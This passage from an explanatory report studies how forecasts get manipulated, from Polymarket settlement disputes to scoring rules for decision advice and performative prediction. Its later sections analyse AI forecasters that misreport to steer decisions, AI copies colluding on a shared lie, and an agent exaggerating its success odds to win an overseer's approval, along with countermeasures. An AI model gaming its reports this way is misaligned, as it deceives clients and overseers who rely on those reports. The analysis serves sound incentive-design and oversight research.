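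Their argument from timing is better. The market makers' exposure built up steadily over the five minutes, so someone insuring against it would have bought Bitcoin along the way. Instead, cumulative net buying was still about zero 215 seconds into the 300, and it rose by roughly $1.7 million in the last ten seconds.

The possibility of manipulation may cost contract buyers money even in a cycle with no manipulator. In the paper's model, Bitcoin dealers suspect that a late purchase is an attempt to push the price up, so they raise their price less in response. As a result, genuine late buying that would have brought the price back to its starting level after an early fall sometimes leaves it just short, and the "up" contract pays nothing. In one numerical example, a buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that pays out only 47 percent of the time.

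### Settling on an average

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 30 June, and Polymarket announced a new settlement rule a month later. From 14 August, the rule used the average price over the last 60 seconds instead of a single price.

If a trader keeps the price d dollars too high for the last ten seconds, a 60-second average rises by only d/6, so she would have to push the price up by 6d to move the average by d. If each additional order moves the price by the same amount, she has to buy six times as much Bitcoin at six times the average premium, and so pays 36 times as much in total premium. She could instead hold the price up by d for the whole minute, but then she would have to keep buying from everyone who noticed that Bitcoin was overpriced on that exchange. Dai and colleagues looked for these longer pushes and found little sign of them.

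The pattern largely disappeared after the change. The late imbalance fell from 30 percent above the baseline in the 79 days before the change to 13 percent above it in the 79 days from 14 August. The extra concentration in close cycles and the reversal after the close disappeared, and, as the table shows, a late push no longer helped the side it favoured.

The study also followed 921 wallets that met its definition of a manipulator in the 79 days before the change. They had made $7.4 million in manipulated cycles and made only $8,000 in such cycles afterwards. Some of that fall would have happened under the old rule, because a group selected for its past profits contains lucky traders whose luck won't last. The win rates are more convincing, since they don't depend on selecting winners. (The change doesn't settle the question of insurance, because averaging also reduces a market maker's need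 to insure in the last few seconds.)

A longer contract also seems to help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled on the same kind of price, but it raised the late imbalance by only about 7 percent and caused no detectable reversal. Bitcoin usually moves further from its starting price over a longer period, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the result. This can explain only part of the difference, because typical price movements grow with the square root of time, and tripling the length should therefore reduce the number of close finishes by only about two fifths. The figure for the fifteen-minute contract also comes from before the five-minute contract launched, when fewer traders may have thought of pushing the price.

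This doesn't contradict the earlier research on price manipulation. Someone who sells an overpriced contract in an election market profits when the votes come in, but someone who sold an "up" contract before a push in the Bitcoin market lost money because the contract paid out. The push faded much as Rhode and Strumpf would have predicted, but only after the contract had settled.

### Sensors and reporters

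Many contracts settle on records kept for other purposes. In April 2026, Polymarket users twice won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint about tampering with the system that measures the city's temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) adds that technicians had inspected the station and its data, and that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperature contracts that month. The evidence made public in April supports a suspicion of tampering but doesn't show who did it or prove a connection to the bets.

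There is better evidence of an attempt to change a news report. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, The Times of Israel's military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had struck an open area near Beit Shemesh and hurt nobody. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and its rules excluded intercepted missiles. Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that strangers began asking him to write that only fragments had fallen. One circulated a fake email in which Fabian appeared to agree. Another offered one of his colleagues a share of the winnings for persuading him. A man calling himself Haim described Fabian's family and threatened that he and others would spend at least $900,000 to "finish" him if his report cost them that much.

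The Washington Post reviewed the messages, and The Philadelphia Inquirer published its report as *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). Fabian told the Post that he had considered making the change because the detail hardly mattered, but realised the demands would never stop if bettors learned they could make money this way. He went to the police instead. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

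The bettors had some basis for their factual question. The Israeli military's daily report mentioned no missile strike on 10 March, and some traders thought the explosion might have come from an intercepted missile. Fabian was confident that it was a warhead, because of the size of the blast and what the military had told him. He also said he wouldn't normally follow up on such a minor incident. His report was accurate enough for readers who wanted to know whether anyone was hurt, but bettors needed it to settle a technical distinction with millions of dollars at stake.

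Traders bet most of that money after the explosion. The Post estimated that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March and that traders wagered another $7 million while the result was in dispute. Fabian puts the total above $14 million. The late traders were betting on how other people would interpret the evidence.

### Votes by token holders

When someone challenges a proposed result on Polymarket, the company refers the dispute to UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote for two or three days. Their voting power depends on how many tokens they have committed. The rules let them vote on contracts they hold. A voter with 100,000 "yes" contracts stands to gain $100,000 if "yes" wins, and her main financial reason to vote honestly is that her tokens may lose value if people stop trusting UMA.

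The largest dispute of 2026 concerned peace between the United States and Iran. Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reports that when the two countries announced a deal in mid-June, Polymarket had already hosted more than $345 million of trading on whether and when they would sign one. (Trading volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so the amount at stake was smaller.) The contract required a permanent end to hostilities and excluded temporary agreements. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that the memorandum promised an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but also gave the parties 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Critics added that the formal signing took place on 17 June, two days after the deadline of the contract with the most money on it. The voters still settled that contract as "yes".

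The losing traders blamed a few large token holders. One trader calculated that the seven largest voters had 50.3 percent of the voting power and all chose "yes". Dina (2026) wrote in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine holders controlled half the power in such votes. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) counted 565 voters and mentioned an analysis that found at least three wallets that had bet on "yes" and voted for it.

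These numbers show that a small group could decide a vote, but not that one stole this vote. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that 99 percent of the voting power was behind "yes" while voting was under way. If the final result was similar and the seven did hold 50.3 percent, about 98 percent of the remaining power also went to "yes". Smaller voters may have followed the large ones, and the three wallets had a clear conflict of interest. But the agreement contained language supporting both answers, and no public evidence shows that the conflicted wallets changed the result. The Block also notes that traders had fought over another resolution earlier that month, concerning sales of Bitcoin by the company Strategy.

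A forecaster does best by predicting the recorded outcome, as with the rain gauge under a tree, whether the voters are corrupt or just read the contract differently. One trader told CTech that he could have sold at an 80 percent loss when reports of a deal came out, but held on because he was sure that a permanent agreement was impossible. He may have been right about the agreement, but he lost 100,000 shekels because he was wrong about how the vote would go.

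The gap matters most for unlikely events. Let p be the probability that an event happens, m the chance that the voters miss it if it does, and f the chance that they record it if it doesn't. The honest price is then

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If p is 0.01, m is zero and f is 0.05, the contract is worth about six cents, and about five of those come from possible mistakes by the voters. Someone who reads the price as the probability of the event will think the event is about six times as likely as the traders do.

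### What the designers can change

Averaging makes prices harder to manipulate because honest trading supplies many readings, and a manipulator has to distort a large part of them. Closing auctions use the same principle by pooling many traders' orders into one price. Nasdaq's binary options on the Nasdaq-100 index, which US regulators approved in April 2026, settle on such a price. For temperatures, an exchange could use the median of several stations, so heating one sensor would achieve little. It would also have to avoid contracts on a single station's daily high, which a few hot minutes can change.

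A missile strike or a signature is a single event, so there is no series of readings to average. An exchange could require two or more independent reports, but they may all repeat one journalist, and only one journalist may have checked a minor incident. Clearer rules would have helped with the Iran contract, for example by stating whether a memorandum that calls for further talks counts as permanent. But contract writers can't foresee every ambiguous document that governments might sign.

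Dai and colleagues also suggest limiting how many contracts one trader may hold. This reduces the reward for changing the event, the sensor or the report, and it works if the reward falls below the cost of the interference. The limit is hard to enforce on Polymarket, where one person can open many wallets. The same problem would undermine a ban on voting by contract holders. Closing the market as soon as a dispute begins would be easier, and would have kept out most of the money in the missile contract, but traders who already held contracts would be unable to sell them before the result.

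An exchange can also decide for itself how contracts settle. Kalshi's users complained in March when it refused to pay out on contracts about the removal of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, citing its policy against bets on a person's death. A named outside arbitrator with a reputation to protect could declare her interests and would have more to lose from a corrupt decision than an anonymous token holder, but bettors would also know whom to threaten.

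## Reports that decide what is done

An expert who advises on a decision can change the outcome through her report alone, because the client acts on it. Suppose a company can launch one of two products. It asks an expert for each product's chance of success and launches the one with the higher number. A year later, it pays her according to a strictly proper score of her forecast for that product. It can't score her forecast for the other product, because that product was never launched.

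Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward bad advice. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) retells their example, in which the first product has a 0.5 chance of success, the second has a 0.25 chance, and the company uses the log score. If the expert reports both chances honestly, the company launches the first product and her expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. If she instead reports 0.2 for the first product and an honest 0.25 for the second, the company launches the second. Her expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or −0.562, while the company's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

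A forecaster with an ordinary side payoff has to weigh it against the score she expects to lose by misreporting, but this expert loses nothing by lying, because her only false number is for a product that the company never launches. If the company checks her record over many such decisions, every forecast it can check will have been honest.

### Why predictable failures pay

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond the log score. If a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and the client always takes the action with the best forecast, some experts will gain by steering the client to a worse action. The chart of tangent lines shows why this happens with two outcomes. A rule that treats success and failure alike has a curve G that is symmetric around 0.5 and lowest there. An honest expert therefore expects to earn least on an action with even odds, and would rather the client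 took one that will almost certainly fail.

With two options, the expert's interests conflict with the client's whenever the two chances of success add up to less than one. An expert advising on two experimental drugs with 10 and 5 percent chances of success would expect 91 cents from a one-dollar Brier payment if the client develops the better drug and 95 cents if it develops the worse one. The conflict can be much larger when there are many possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* compares a good action whose outcomes are all equally likely with a bad action whose outcome is certain. With ten outcomes, their version of the quadratic score pays an honest expert 0.1 on average for the good action and 1 for the bad one.

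A client who can say which outcome she prefers can fix the problem when there is only one expert. Othman and Sandholm's solution amounts to making the one-dollar Brier payment and taking back a dollar if the product fails. An honest expert then expects p² dollars, which rises with the chance of success. In the first example, the expert expects 25 cents if the company launches the better product and 6 cents if it launches the worse one. This is the previous section's bonus for shipping on time, with a dollar taken off every payment. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends the solution to many other decision rules.

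Even then, the rule is not strictly proper. If the expert believes the two products' chances are 0.5 and 0.25, she can report 0.1 for the second without changing the decision or her pay. No scoring rule can prevent such harmless lies if the client always takes the action that looks best. At best, the client can use a quasi-strictly proper rule, which strictly rewards honesty about the action taken and never rewards a lie about the others.

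### Decision markets

In 1999, Hanson proposed using prediction markets to make decisions. A company choosing between two products would open a market for each, launch the product with the higher final price, and cancel all trades in the other market. As in his scoring-rule market, each trader would earn the score of her forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced.

A trader in such a market makes money only by improving the forecast for the action that the client then takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 0.4 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because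 she did not improve the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she believes is the worse choice. She then expects to earn 2/9 under a quadratic score with twice the usual penalty, or about 11 cents under a Brier score that pays up to one dollar.

Taking back a dollar for failure does not solve this problem, because the trader she replaces loses the same dollar and the two amounts cancel. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the market gives two actions chances of 0.8 and 0.3, while a trader believes 0.8 and 0.75. If she honestly corrects the second number, the client still takes the first action, and she earns nothing. If she raises it to 0.81, the client takes the second action, and she expects to earn

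(0.75 − 0.3)² − (0.81 − 0.75)² = 0.199

dollars. (Chen and Kash give about 0.15, but their formula gives 0.199.) The first term is her reward for correcting the old forecast, and the second is the cost of exaggerating. A later trader with the same beliefs has no reason to correct the 0.81, because the client would then go back to the first action and cancel trades on the second. The market can therefore remain stuck on the wrong choice even if everyone in it knows better.

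### Sometimes taking the worse option

The client can make the expert care about every forecast by giving every action some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues divide the score for the chosen action by the probability with which the client chose it. If the client chooses an action with probability d and its forecast would score S, the expert receives S/d with probability d, which adds S to her expected score. Her expected score is therefore the sum of the scores she would earn if the client took every action and scored each forecast, so she cannot raise it by using her reports to change the probabilities.

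Suppose the company launches the better-looking product 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time. With one-dollar Brier payments, an honest expert expects 75 cents for the product with a 0.5 chance and 81 cents for the one with a 0.25 chance, a total of $1.56. If she reports 0.2 instead of 0.5 for the better product, she expects nine cents less, the usual loss from misreporting by 30 percentage points, so she no longer gains anything from steering the launch.

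Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will study every topic only if the assistant might grade any question, and they will divide their effort fairly only if a question that is rarely graded counts for more when it is. The paper also proves that a decision market needs this randomness. If an action has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that action have the same best report, so the report can't be the unique best one for both. (For a single expert, a few exceptional forecasts may rule out an action, but there is always another forecast, as close as one likes, that does not.)

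Choosing actions at random does not by itself make honest reporting the best strategy. Chen and Kash give an example in which the client chooses each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success, and uses a score that is strictly proper for a single expert under that decision rule. If the market's current forecasts for two actions are 0.8 and 0.7, a trader who agrees with them does best by changing both to 0.75. She gains only 0.005, but her report removes all the information about which action is better, and later traders who share her beliefs have no reason to restore it. She benefits from misreporting because her report changes how often the client takes each action, and therefore what the trader before her expects to earn. Chen and colleagues remove that effect by dividing the score by the probability of the action taken.

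The client keeps reports honest by sometimes taking an action she knows is worse. In the product example, this lowers the average chance of success by only 1.25 percentage points. She can reduce the loss by choosing the worse product less often, but payments then become more extreme. A one-dollar score becomes a payment of up to $20 if she launches the worse product 5 percent of the time, and up to $1,000 if she launches it once in a thousand times. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves the market operator's risk to a third party.

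Choosing at random, with some chance for every action, does not help if one of the actions could be catastrophic. A hospital can't promise to give one patient in a thousand a drug it believes is lethal, and experts would be right not to believe it. Chen and colleagues note that experts need only believe that every action has some chance, so the client can choose the exact probabilities after reading the forecasts. But she still has to draw at random and accept the result. Hudson adds that developers training an AI forecaster this way would need enormous amounts of data to learn anything from actions chosen with tiny probabilities.

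### Paying for a recommendation

The client could instead ask the expert which action to take and pay more when that action turns out well. Oesterheld and Conitzer study the case where an expert recommends an action and predicts its result. The client always follows the recommendation, and so never has to take an action she believes is worse.

They prove that every rule that makes honesty optimal amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. Selling the shares is a version of the ticket shop from the start of the report. Suppose a share pays one dollar if the product succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the shop spreads one share evenly over all prices from zero to one dollar. An expert who believes her recommended product has a 0.5 chance of success buys the half-share priced below 50 cents. It costs her 12.5 cents and pays 25 cents on average, so she expects a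 profit of 12.5 cents. A product with a 0.25 chance would bring her an expected profit of only about 3 cents. The number of shares she buys reveals how good she thinks the product is, and owning them gives her a reason to recommend the best one. If the client doubles the number of shares, the payments are the same as under Othman and Sandholm's rule.

With more than two outcomes, a share pays in proportion to the client's utility from the outcome. The expert then reveals the expected utility of her recommendation but has no strict incentive to reveal anything else about it. Suppose a project can make nothing, $50 million or $100 million, and the client cares only about average profit. The expert believes the chances are 10, 80 and 10 percent. If she reports 45, 10 and 45 percent, the average is still $50 million and her expected pay does not change. The client gets the right recommendation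 but may be badly wrong about the risk of making nothing.

A client can't recover this information by adding a reward for the full forecast. If honest experts earned more for the safer of two projects with equal average profits, an expert would still prefer the safer one when the riskier one was slightly more profitable on average. Pay for honest reports must therefore be the same for all forecasts with the same expected utility. The curve G is then flat in the directions that change the forecast but not its expected utility, so misreports in those directions don't reduce the expert's pay. The client can still reward predictions of things that her action doesn't affect. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, for example, the expert can earn an ordinary Brier score for predicting evidence that the client will see before acting.

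Chen and colleagues independently study rules for recommendations and find that such rules exist for any client who maximizes an expected value, but not for every kind of preference. A client who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either for certain can't be sure of getting her preferred recommendation.

Paying in shares works well for a firm that cares about profit and can measure it. It is much less useful for a government that cares about health, fairness and cost, because the government must first put a number on every outcome. Hudson also points out that an action may change what the client values or her ability to report how well it turned out. An expert who owns shares then has a reason to recommend an action that makes the client report satisfaction, even if it serves her badly. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a client with several experts must also stop them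 from selling shares short, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

### Two experts in competition

In Hudson's solution, the client asks at least two experts to forecast the outcome of every action. She pays each expert a strictly proper score for the action she takes, minus the average score of the others. An action that is easy to predict raises every expert's score by the same amount, so no expert gains by steering the client towards it. The solution requires neither random choices nor a formula for the client's utility.

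The client takes the action that gets the most favorable forecast from any expert, a decision rule that Hudson calls optimistic-max. The table shows two experts' expected log scores for the earlier products, which have chances of 0.5 and 0.25. Both experts report honestly except where stated.

| Expert A | Expert B | Product launched | A's net score | B's net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Better | 0 | 0 |
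| Says 0.2 for the better product | Honest | Better | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| Says 0.2 for the better product | Says 0.2 for the better product | Worse | 0 | 0 |
| Says 0.6 for the worse product | Honest | Worse | −0.253 | 0.253 |

When both experts understate the better product's chances, the company launches the worse one and neither expert gains. But either expert could then report 0.5 instead, which would make the company launch the better product, and she would gain 0.223 while the other loses. The joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no expert can gain by changing only her own report.

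Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes her preferred action and every expert is honest about it. The proof relies on every net score being zero in equilibrium. If one expert exaggerated an inferior action enough to get it chosen, another could earn a positive score by reporting the truth about it. If one expert understated the best action, another could get it chosen and earn a positive score by reporting the truth about it. Forecasts for rejected actions can still be wrong, but not by so much that a rival would gain from getting one of them chosen. Hudson also proves that any rule with these properties that treats actions, outcomes and experts alike must be zero-sum.

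A client who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average them all instead. With two experts, this is safe if her preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition called independence. With three, it can fail. Suppose the true chances are 0.9 for the better action and 0.8 for the other, but all three experts report 0 and 0.8. One expert acting alone can raise the average for the better action to at most 0.33 and lower the average for the other to no lower than 0.53, so the decision stays the same and all three still score zero. Hudson shows that this kind of equilibrium disappears if groups of experts can change their reports together, or if the client sometimes leaves a randomly chosen expert out of the average.

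Experts can also harm the client by colluding. Their net scores always add up to zero, so two experts cannot make money from the client this way. But if both want the client to choose the worse product for some outside reason, they can tell the same lie and still score zero, as they would if both were honest. Only the temptation to betray each other by telling the truth protects the client. That temptation is weak if the experts trust each other, and it may be absent if they are two copies of an AI model that reason in the same way. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that experts care only about their scores.

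A more common difficulty is that the theorem assumes all the experts know the true probabilities. If one expert knows more about an action than the others do, she can gain by getting it chosen. Suppose two experts both give the first action a 0.8 chance of success, but one knows that the second has a 0.75 chance while her rival honestly reports 0.3. By reporting 0.81 for the second action, the informed expert gets the worse action chosen and expects to gain 0.199 on a one-dollar Brier payment. The decision-market example works the same way, with the previous trader's forecast in place of the rival's. Clients usually consult several experts because they know different things, so this assumption limits the theorem's use outside AI training. In AI training, a developer can compare two copies of one model.

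Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simulated problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated client chose actions with higher expected utility more often. The forecasting models were trained with the log score, and the training procedure let them improve their scores by influencing the client's choice as well as by being accurate.

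Without competition, the models became the most accurate about the actions the client took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The client's utility stopped improving at about the same time. When Hudson trained models against copies of themselves, accuracy and utility kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had learned to manipulate the client. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that ignored the model's influence on the choice.

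The slight differences came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. They show that the method tolerates some disagreement, but random noise is not the same as one expert knowing something the other doesn't. Hudson has not yet tested the method on real data.

Hudson shows that a client with thousands of possible actions doesn't need to compare them all at once. She can split them into two halves, ask which half contains the best option, and repeat with that half, so 1,024 actions take ten rounds. Competition also makes random choices less risky. A client who wants honest forecasts of several actions can choose at random among only those she is willing to take, so she never has to risk a lethal drug.

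### Experts who want a particular decision

The experts discussed so far care about the decision only because it affects their scores. Others, like the division head who wants her product funded, want a particular decision for its own sake. Boutilier also describes a hiring committee member who exaggerates the chance that one candidate will accept another job, so that the committee makes its first offer to someone she prefers.

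Boutilier's remedy is again to deduct from the expert's score what the decision is worth to the expert. Suppose a company will fund a product if the division head's forecast probability of high demand is at least 0.6, and funding is worth $4 to her. She believes the probability is 0.5. Under the $100 Brier payment, she expects $75 from an honest report. If she reports 0.6, her expected payment falls by $1 but she gets the funding, so she is $3 better off. If the company deducts $4 from her pay whenever it funds the product, reporting 0.6 leaves her $1 worse off than reporting honestly.

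Every proper compensation rule consists of a proper score, which the company can choose freely, minus the full value of the decision to the expert. The company doesn't have to announce its funding threshold in advance. If it publishes the score and promises to deduct the value of whichever decision it makes, the expert will want to be honest whatever she believes about the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret without the deduction would reduce her incentive to lie but not remove it.

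The deduction can make experts unwilling to advise. Suppose the company also deducts the $75 that anyone could earn by reporting 0.5. A division head who believes 0.6 then expects to earn $1 for her forecast but loses $4 when the company funds the product, so advising costs her $3 on average. If she thinks the company would fund the product anyway, she will say nothing. To make sure she takes part whatever she expects the company to do without her advice, the company must add $4 to every payment, which in effect pays her $4 whenever it turns the product down.

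Compensating an expert for her stake in the decision is affordable if that stake is small compared with the client's, or if she and the client usually want the same thing. It becomes expensive with many experts, because each may need compensation for her own stake. It also requires that the decision not affect what the expert is forecasting. For example, a company's decision to fund a product may not change the probability of high demand for that type of product, but it does affect whether a launch can succeed.

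### When a report is also a request for permission

A company can deduct $4 from an employee's pay, but a developer may be unable to deduct the value an AI system places on being allowed to act. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. The agent receives a strictly proper score for accuracy, but whether it may act also depends on the same report, through an approval rule. Someone else has already fixed the score, so the overseer can choose only the approval rule.

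The overseer wants to approve an action whenever its chance of success is above a break-even point. If a success is worth 100 to her, a failure 0 and withholding approval 60, that point is 0.6. Suppose the agent's score has a weight of 1 and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent (equivalent to $4 on a $100 stake). Under the Brier score, exaggerating the chance of success lowers the agent's expected score by the square of the exaggeration, so the agent will exaggerate by up to 0.2 to get approval.

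If the overseer approves every report of at least 0.6, an agent that believes its action has a 0.41 chance of success will report 0.6 and get approval. She could try to weaken this incentive by making the probability of approval rise linearly with the report. Under the Brier score, all agents except those near the ends of the scale would then exaggerate by the same amount, which she could subtract to recover their true beliefs. But she would sometimes approve actions with a 0.3 chance of success and reject actions with a 0.9 chance. She does best by approving every agent whose belief is above 0.6 and none whose belief is below it, which a linear rule cannot do. Any rule that separates agents this sharply must give some of them a strong reason to exaggerate. Lovén and Tarkoma therefore conclude that the overseer's best rule itself makes honest reporting fail.

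She can allow for the exaggeration by raising the bar to the point where an agent exactly at break-even is indifferent between exaggerating and telling the truth. Lovén and Tarkoma call this the reserve report. For the Brier score, it is

0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8

An agent that believes the probability is 0.59 would have to exaggerate by 0.21 to report the 0.8 needed for approval. That would lower its expected score by 0.0441, which is more than approval is worth. An agent that believes the probability is 0.61 reports 0.8 and receives approval, because exaggerating by 0.19 lowers its expected score by only 0.0361.

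| Agent's belief | Report if the bar is 0.6 | Approved? | Report if the bar is 0.8 | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | No | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.5 | No |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

The higher bar leads to the right decision in every row, although it makes two honest agents exaggerate. Every agent with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 reports exactly 0.8, so their beliefs can't be recovered from their reports. This doesn't matter to an overseer who only has to approve or refuse, but it could mislead an engineer who uses the reported 0.8 to decide how many backups the action needs. Lovén and Tarkoma show that an overseer who could charge agents for approval, as in Boutilier's scheme, would get truthful reports but not make better approval decisions.

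The overseer in this example can replace the sudden cutoff at 0.8 with a probability of approval that rises in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.7 to one at 0.8, and the same agents will be approved. If the probability starts rising at 0.6 instead, the slope is too gentle. An agent that believes 0.56 will report 0.66 and be approved 30 percent of the time, while one that believes 0.65 will report 0.75 and be refused 25 percent of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma calculate the minimum slope for any strictly proper score and show that a slightly gentler slope causes very little loss, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope.

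To set the bar, the overseer must know the scoring rule, her own break-even point, and the value of approval to the agent relative to the weight on its score. She does not need to know how many agents are good or bad. The bar also depends on the rule's units. With the same break-even point and a ratio of 0.04, the log score's bar is 0.7307. But on Bickel's common scale, with a $4 prize, it would be about 0.805, almost the same as the Brier score's.

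The value of approval is the hardest of these to find out. If it is 0.09 when the overseer assumes 0.04, agents with beliefs as low as 0.5 will clear the bar of 0.8. If it is only 0.01, agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7 will not exaggerate, and she will refuse actions she should have approved. A company can estimate what a decision is worth to an employee from her salary and career prospects, but an overseer would have to infer what it is worth to an AI system from the system's behaviour. The model also assumes that all agents value approval equally. If some want it more than others, a single bar can't sort them perfectly.

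If approval is worth more than 0.16 in this example, no bar can exclude every agent with a belief below 0.6, because some of them would report 1 to be approved. The overseer can still deter them by approving reports of 1 only some of the time. If approval is worth 0.25, approving 64 percent of these reports reduces its expected value to 0.16. But she would then also refuse more than a third of the good actions.

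Comparing reports with outcomes reveals exaggeration slowly. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of observations needed grows as the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so detecting a two-point exaggeration takes about 100 times as many observations as detecting a 20-point one. An overseer with many agents may notice signs of it sooner, because the reports will cluster at exactly 0.8.

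## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can change its own outcome even when no single client acts on it, because many readers may each react a little. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. A function f turns the announced probability r into the probability that results:

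f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

If the newspaper announces 0.3, the chance of a run becomes about 0.25. If it announces 0.75, the chance becomes 0.77. Only three forecasts remain accurate after readers react to them: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the fixed points of f. Researchers call forecasts with this kind of influence performative, and Oesterheld and colleagues treat a performative forecast as honest if it is a fixed point.

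Suppose the newspaper scores the system with the one-dollar Brier payment. The system's expected payment is 91 cents if it announces 0.1 or 0.9, and 76 cents if it announces 0.6. If it announces 1, the chance of a run is 0.946. It then earns the full dollar if the run happens and nothing otherwise, so its expected payment is 94.6 cents, the highest it can get. A system that maximizes its expected score will therefore announce that a run is certain. That forecast is about five percentage points too high, and it makes a run very likely at a bank that would have had a 10 percent chance of one if the system had announced 0.1.

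### Can a public forecast be right?

Economists first asked whether an accurate public forecast was possible. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election predictions, replied with a theorem from topology. For a yes/no question, the argument can be drawn on a square chart, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. The curve f can't start below the diagonal at the left edge or end above it at the right edge, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast there is accurate.

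People's reactions to a forecast can change abruptly at a threshold. Boeken and colleagues describe policymakers who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a surge in Covid-19 cases is above 0.5, and do nothing otherwise. Distancing always prevents the surge, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above 0.5 therefore results in a probability of 0, and any other forecast results in a probability of 1, so no forecast is correct. Under the Brier payment, the best report is 0.5, which earns 75 cents even though a surge is then certain. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found a related problem in a model of a whole economy. Unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

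A forecaster can get around jumps by randomizing. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a learning algorithm can always find forecasts that are calibrated after they influence the outcome, without knowing f and with about as much data as ordinary prediction requires. In his example, the resulting probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 0.5 and one percentage point below any higher forecast. No single forecast is accurate, but a forecaster who chooses randomly between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average.

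Perdomo also shows that such a forecaster can have the worst possible squared error. In the example, her average error is 0.25, because the event has a 50 percent chance of happening. If she always announced 1, the event would happen 99 percent of the time and her average error would be 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should steer outcomes as well as match them. That is reasonable if people benefit from predictability, but some predictable outcomes, such as bank runs, are harmful.

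The question of incentives came later. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions, could still affect the world through its answers. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into mainstream machine learning. In one of their examples, a lender predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They distinguish a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error once its own influence is counted, from a performatively stable one, which is the best model for the data it produces. When a strictly proper rule scores a single probability, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. The optimal forecast maximizes the score, as does the announcement that a bank run is certain.

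*Inner and Outer Alignment Failures in current forecasting systems* (NunoSempere, 2020) lists similar problems outside machine learning. Election forecasts can affect elections, forecasts of Ebola's spread affect the measures taken against it, and a stock probably rises if Warren Buffett predicts it will.

### Why influence pays

On the chart of tangent lines, a forecaster who reports r and thereby produces the probability f(r) expects to earn

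G(r) + G'(r)(f(r) − r)

The derivative of this with respect to r is

G''(r)(f(r) − r) + f'(r)G'(r)

The first term pulls her towards accuracy. The second is her reward for influence: f'(r) is how much a higher report raises the probability of the event, and G'(r) is how much more she earns if the event happens than if it doesn't. At a fixed point the first term is zero, but the second usually isn't. Her best report, unless it is 0 or 1, satisfies

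r − f(r) = f'(r)G'(r)/G''(r)

This resembles the earlier formula for a side payoff, except that the side payoff now comes from the scoring rule itself. Larger stakes therefore don't help. If the client multiplies every payment by ten, G' and G'' both grow tenfold and the error stays the same.

Under a rule that treats yes and no alike, G' is positive above 0.5 and negative below it. More predictable outcomes therefore earn a higher expected score, so the forecaster gains by making the likelier outcome even more likely.

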